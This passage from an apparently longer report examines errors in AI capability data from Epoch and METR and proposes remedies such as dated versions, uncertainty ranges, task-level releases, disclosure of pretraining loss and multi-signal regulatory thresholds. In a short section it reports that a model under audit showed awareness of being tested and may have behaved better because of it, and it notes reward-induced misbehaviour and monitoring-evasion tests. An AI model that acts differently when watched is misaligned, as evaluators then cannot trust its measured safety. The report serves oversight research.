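None of the known errors in Epoch's or METR's data involves invented records or pressure from a government. METR found and announced its own mistake in the curve, and Epoch published the error rate of its own benchmark. The Surgisphere and World Bank cases are therefore weak evidence about what has happened with these figures so far, though they are a warning about what could happen as more money and regulation come to depend on them. AI companies do have an interest in the results, and some fund the organisations that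 measure their models.

The link from data to decision is also much clearer in medicine than in AI. The WHO's head cited the Surgisphere study when explaining the pause, and hospitals gave beta-blockers because guidelines told them to. For AI, the public record rarely shows that a decision was based on a specific figure, so nobody can yet calculate how much harm a wrong figure has done.

Finally, all six cases are well known because somebody found the error. They cannot show how often errors go unnoticed, and errors may typically take much longer to correct than those in the table did. The same limits apply to the known mistakes in AI data.

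## Which practices stop errors from spreading?

Dated archives and correction notices are easy to provide, but they only help people notice that a figure they reused has changed. To find the error, someone has to examine results task by task, see a developer's own records or repeat the measurement, all of which are harder. People who write laws and company policies also have to allow for errors that nobody has found yet.

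### Keeping old versions

ALFRED, a free database from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, keeps earlier vintages of US economic statistics. A user can look up the official figure for a past quarter's output as it stood on a given date, before later revisions. Orphanides had to rebuild the Fed's old figures before he could judge its interest-rate decisions. For many series, an archive lets researchers download the old figures instead.

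The main AI sources each offer part of this. Our World in Data gives the date of its copy of Epoch's database. METR publishes its code, the data for both versions of its time horizon, and a dated list of updates. Epoch's changelog covers its documentation but not the entries for individual models, where a reader would most need it.

METR corrected its curve in March 2026 without changing the version number, so a "Time Horizon 1.1" figure can come from before or after the correction. The correction lowered the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 from 14 hours to 12. Readers could tell the two apart if METR used a new version number, such as 1.1.1, or put the calculation date next to each figure.

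Labels let a careful reader work out what went wrong, but they don't stop careless copying. The course page, for example, combined METR's new doubling time with an old horizon. Labels also take almost no effort. Epoch's whole table has fewer than 4,000 models, so keeping a monthly copy at a permanent address would take little more than storage space.

### Showing the uncertainty

Epoch AI publishes a lower and an upper bound beside each ECI score. Gemini 3 Pro's bounds are 6.8 points apart, which corresponds to a typical error of about 2.1 points. If two models have independent errors of that size and one leads by 2 points, the chance that it is really ahead is

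Φ(2 / (2.1 × √2)) ≈ 75%.

Someone who sees only the ranking would not guess that the order has a one in four chance of being wrong.

Regulators can also use uncertainty ranges to set a safety margin. Suppose an agency wants to request the developer's records in 90% of cases where a model's true training compute is exactly at the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. If estimation errors are lognormal and average zero on a logarithmic scale, the agency has to start requesting records at estimates well below the threshold.

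| Epoch's grade for the estimate | Ask for records above |
|---|---|
| Confident | 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Likely | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Speculative | about 7 × 10^24 FLOP |

In Kumar and Manning's forecast, the number of models roughly doubles with each tenfold drop in the threshold, so the margin for "likely" estimates would nearly double the list of models to check. The extra work seems manageable if the first step is only a letter asking for records.

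Published uncertainty ranges don't account for errors that the statistical model ignores. METR's intervals, for example, treat every human completion time as exact. METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, which covers some of what the intervals miss. METR printed this warning on the chart, so anyone who copies the chart also copies the warning.

### Telling users about corrections

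Most producers correct a figure on their own page and leave users to find the correction themselves. Research on retracted papers suggests that this works badly. Journals mark retractions prominently, which makes them much harder to miss than a small note on a data page. Yet nearly four fifths of the retracted microRNA articles in one study were cited again after retraction, though some of the citing papers may already have been in press or may have mentioned the retraction.

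Contacting users directly has worked at least once, when Anthropic prompted Ethan Mollick to correct his compute figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch could do the same for its best-known users, since it knows that Stanford HAI, Our World in Data and the AI Futures Project rely on its data. A useful notice would give the old and new values, the reason for the change and the date. For example, Stanford HAI could then tell whether to recalculate its estimate of Grok 4's emissions.

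Epoch could limit notices to compute estimates that change by more than a factor of two or cross a legal threshold, since people would stop reading the notices if it sent one for every small revision. It can't email people who download the data anonymously, but it could add two columns to the file showing each entry's previous value and the date it changed.

### Publishing results task by task

A notice can only go out once someone has found the error, and errors are hard to find from an average score. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), a position paper, argues that evaluators should release the results for every task along with the overall score. The release would include the task, the exact input and settings, the model's response and the score it received. Every benchmark run already produces these records, but evaluators routinely discard them.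 To show that a common format is practical, the paper introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 tasks.

Records like these would have made some known faults obvious. Anyone who looked through the LegalBench answers would have seen the grading program reject $259,487.13 when that was the right amount. Statistics can also pick out tasks worth checking. Stronger models usually do better than weaker ones on a sound task, so if the weaker ones do better, the answer key may be wrong. This comparison doesn't work for a task that every model fails, because the results look the same whether the task is broken or just very hard.

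How organisers choose tasks can also bias a benchmark. In *Benchmarking is Broken*, Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) give the example of two equally able models that each solve half of a pool of tasks. A benchmark of only the tasks that the first model solves and the second fails would score them 100% and 0%. They see a similar problem in Humanity's Last Exam, whose organisers kept only questions that five chosen models had failed. That puts those five at a disadvantage against any new model. Outsiders would also need the results for the rejected questions to measure the effect.

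Publishing tasks makes contamination more likely. The position paper describes this risk as manageable. Wohnig and colleagues propose a compromise in which organisers keep the current tasks secret, replace a fixed share each round, and publish the retired tasks, which are never used for scoring again. Organisers would also publish a hash of each task in advance. A hash is a short code calculated from a text that changes if the text changes, so outsiders could later confirm that the organisers had not swapped the questions. LiveBench, a benchmark updated monthly, already releases its tasks after use.

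The compromise delays the discovery of errors and needs a constant supply of new tasks. If a benchmark has 500 tasks and replaces the oldest quarter each round, it needs 125 new ones each round, and a broken task can distort scores for four rounds before outsiders see it. Few organisations could afford this for tasks that take a person days. Until the tasks are public, everyone also has to trust whoever runs the benchmark.

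METR keeps most of its tasks private but releases the result of each attempt and how long humans took on the tasks. Nguyen and Fithian, and several others, were able to test METR's statistical choices with this data, but it would not have been enough to find a confusing instruction or a faulty scoring program. Any benchmark that governments rely on should come with at least this much data, since releasing it adds very little risk of contamination.

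### What developers could disclose

A developer can correct an outside estimate of training compute without giving the exact number. Suppose Epoch has a speculative estimate of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for a model, and the developer confirms only that the true figure is below 10^26. If the errors are lognormal, this rules out about 70% of the probability and lowers the median estimate to about 3.4 × 10^25. Regulators could ask for more detail in private, but a private answer would not correct the public database.

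Disclosure could also cover what training achieved. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models in support of his proposal for shared limits on AI development. He acknowledged that this helps competitors see where OpenAI stands, but considered shared standards more urgent. To calculate the loss, a developer has the model predict a test text of N tokens:

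loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N,

where p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first token before seeing it, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of zero.

The test text for OpenAI's loss figures comes from the company's own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki as expecting models with a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7 to have further transformative capabilities.

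The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives the loss of OpenAI's unreleased November model as 0.732. At the recent pace, OpenAI would reach Pachocki's range in two and a half to four months. At the earlier pace, it would take about a year and a half to reach the top of the range and almost two and a half years to reach the bottom. The date depends almost entirely on whether the faster trend is real. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test text is small.

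Comparing companies is harder because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one company divides the text into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes its loss per token look lower. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this, but the companies would also have to use the same text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could fairly easily create a shared text (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*).

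In his reply to Pachocki, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but he gave three reasons why it should not be the only basis for a limit. The first is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. According to 机器之心, OpenAI's o3 had a higher loss than GPT-4.5 (0.902 versus 0.876), yet it scored 149 on Anthropic's version of the ECI, while GPT-4.5 scored only 137. A limit barring models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points to GPT-4o, which had roughly the same loss as o3 but scored only 127.

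Kaplan's second reason is that a company can make its loss look worse at almost no cost, for example by changing the training objective. Customers don't pay for low loss, but to lower its ECI score, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about it. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a very capable model that never produces the letter Z because it gives every token containing one a probability of zero. Its loss is therefore infinite on any text with a Z. Auditors would easily notice that trick, but to catch subtler ones they might have to read the training code and data, and train the model further to bring out hidden abilities.

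The third reason is safety. If companies could not improve pretraining, they would probably apply more reinforcement learning to smaller models, which Kaplan considers riskier because a badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, the misalignment score fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2 (lower is better). Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness of being tested and may have behaved better as a result.

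Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add the ECI, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would test unreleased models. Larsen and colleagues would support even a simple limit on loss if a reasonable third party judged compliance. However, they warn that companies could save up better training methods and catch up quickly once the limit was lifted.

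Publishing loss on a shared text would help expose errors in other data, whatever happens to the limits. Loss does not depend on answer keys or on how long people take to complete tasks, so it avoids two of the main faults in benchmark scores and time horizons.

### Rules with several triggers

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that new ways of improving models threatened to undermine rules based on the scale of pretraining. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan now thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single training run. A rule could use several signals instead, but whoever writes it must decide how many should trigger it.

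Suppose a rule has three signals. Each gives a false alarm for 10% of safe models and misses 20% of dangerous ones. In the correlated case below, the errors of any two signals have a correlation of 0.5, because half the time all three signals give the same result.

| The rule applies if | False alarms, independent | Misses, independent | False alarms, correlated | Misses, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
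| Any one signal fires | 27% | 0.8% | 19% | 10% |
| At least two fire | 2.8% | 10% | 6.4% | 15% |
| All three fire | 0.1% | 49% | 5.1% | 34% |

If the signals' errors are independent, requiring only one signal flags nearly every dangerous model but also more than a quarter of the safe ones, while requiring all three almost eliminates false alarms but misses half of the dangerous models. Correlation weakens each design's main advantage, raising misses from 0.8% to 10% when one signal is enough and false alarms from 0.1% to 5% when all three are required. It also somewhat reduces each design's main drawback, but a legislator who assumed independence would still think the rule much safer than it is.

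A rule that combined the ECI with METR's time horizon could easily have this problem. The forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* suggests that the 2024 acceleration in both measures may come from a shared measurement artefact. Pretraining loss would probably be a better measure to combine with the ECI. According to 机器之心's summary of METR's analysis, OpenAI's loss had been falling 4 to 10 times as fast since early 2026 without a comparable acceleration in the ECI. The two evidently measure different things, though this does not prove that their errors are independent.

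False alarms matter less when the first duty they trigger is light. A law could require a short notification if a model triggers any one signal, and independent testing only if it triggers two. With powers like those in the EU, regulators can then designate a dangerous model that triggered no signal or exempt a harmless one. Using these powers requires expert staff, and companies can lobby the regulators who hold them.

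Thresholds also need a planned review, like the one that helped the WHO end its hydroxychloroquine pause quickly. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold a year, a level that required 10^26 FLOP when a law passed would require about 3 × 10^25 after one year and less than 4 × 10^24 after three. According to 机器之心, Anthropic has been calling since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. A review works better if legislators' inaction has a consequence, for example if the threshold falls automatically unless they vote to keep it.

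### Paying for a second measurement

A second measurement is the most expensive practice, and it is worth the money only if the new team avoids the first team's mistakes. Two sources whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 provide about as much information as 1.1 independent sources, so a second benchmark built from the same kind of software bugs would add little.

The best use of a small budget may be to check the weakest part of an existing measure. For example, most of METR's human times for its longest tasks are estimates. Another organisation could hire its own professionals to do ten of these tasks, without telling them METR's estimates. Checking each 16-hour task would take about 220 hours of work, so ten would take about 2,200 hours and cost $220,000 at $100 an hour.

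Having a new team time ten tasks again would be just about enough to find a large error. Based on METR's figures for the errors in staff estimates and human attempts, the average ratio between the old and new times would have a typical error of about a factor of 1.5. If METR had overestimated the times for all the long tasks by a factor of two, the check would probably reveal it, but an overestimate of 30% would be too small to distinguish from noise. The new team should also recruit people in a different way, since otherwise both sets of times could be too long for the same reason.

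Governments can pay for such work through bodies like the UK AI Security Institute, whose cyber tasks already provide a partial check on METR's trend. Philanthropic funders can help too. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has called for work on the science of capability evaluation, which it described as underdeveloped. Funders should choose the tasks and commit to publishing the result before anyone knows whether it will agree with METR's. If they ordered a second measurement only when METR's looked wrong, they would learn little about how often METR's measurements are right.
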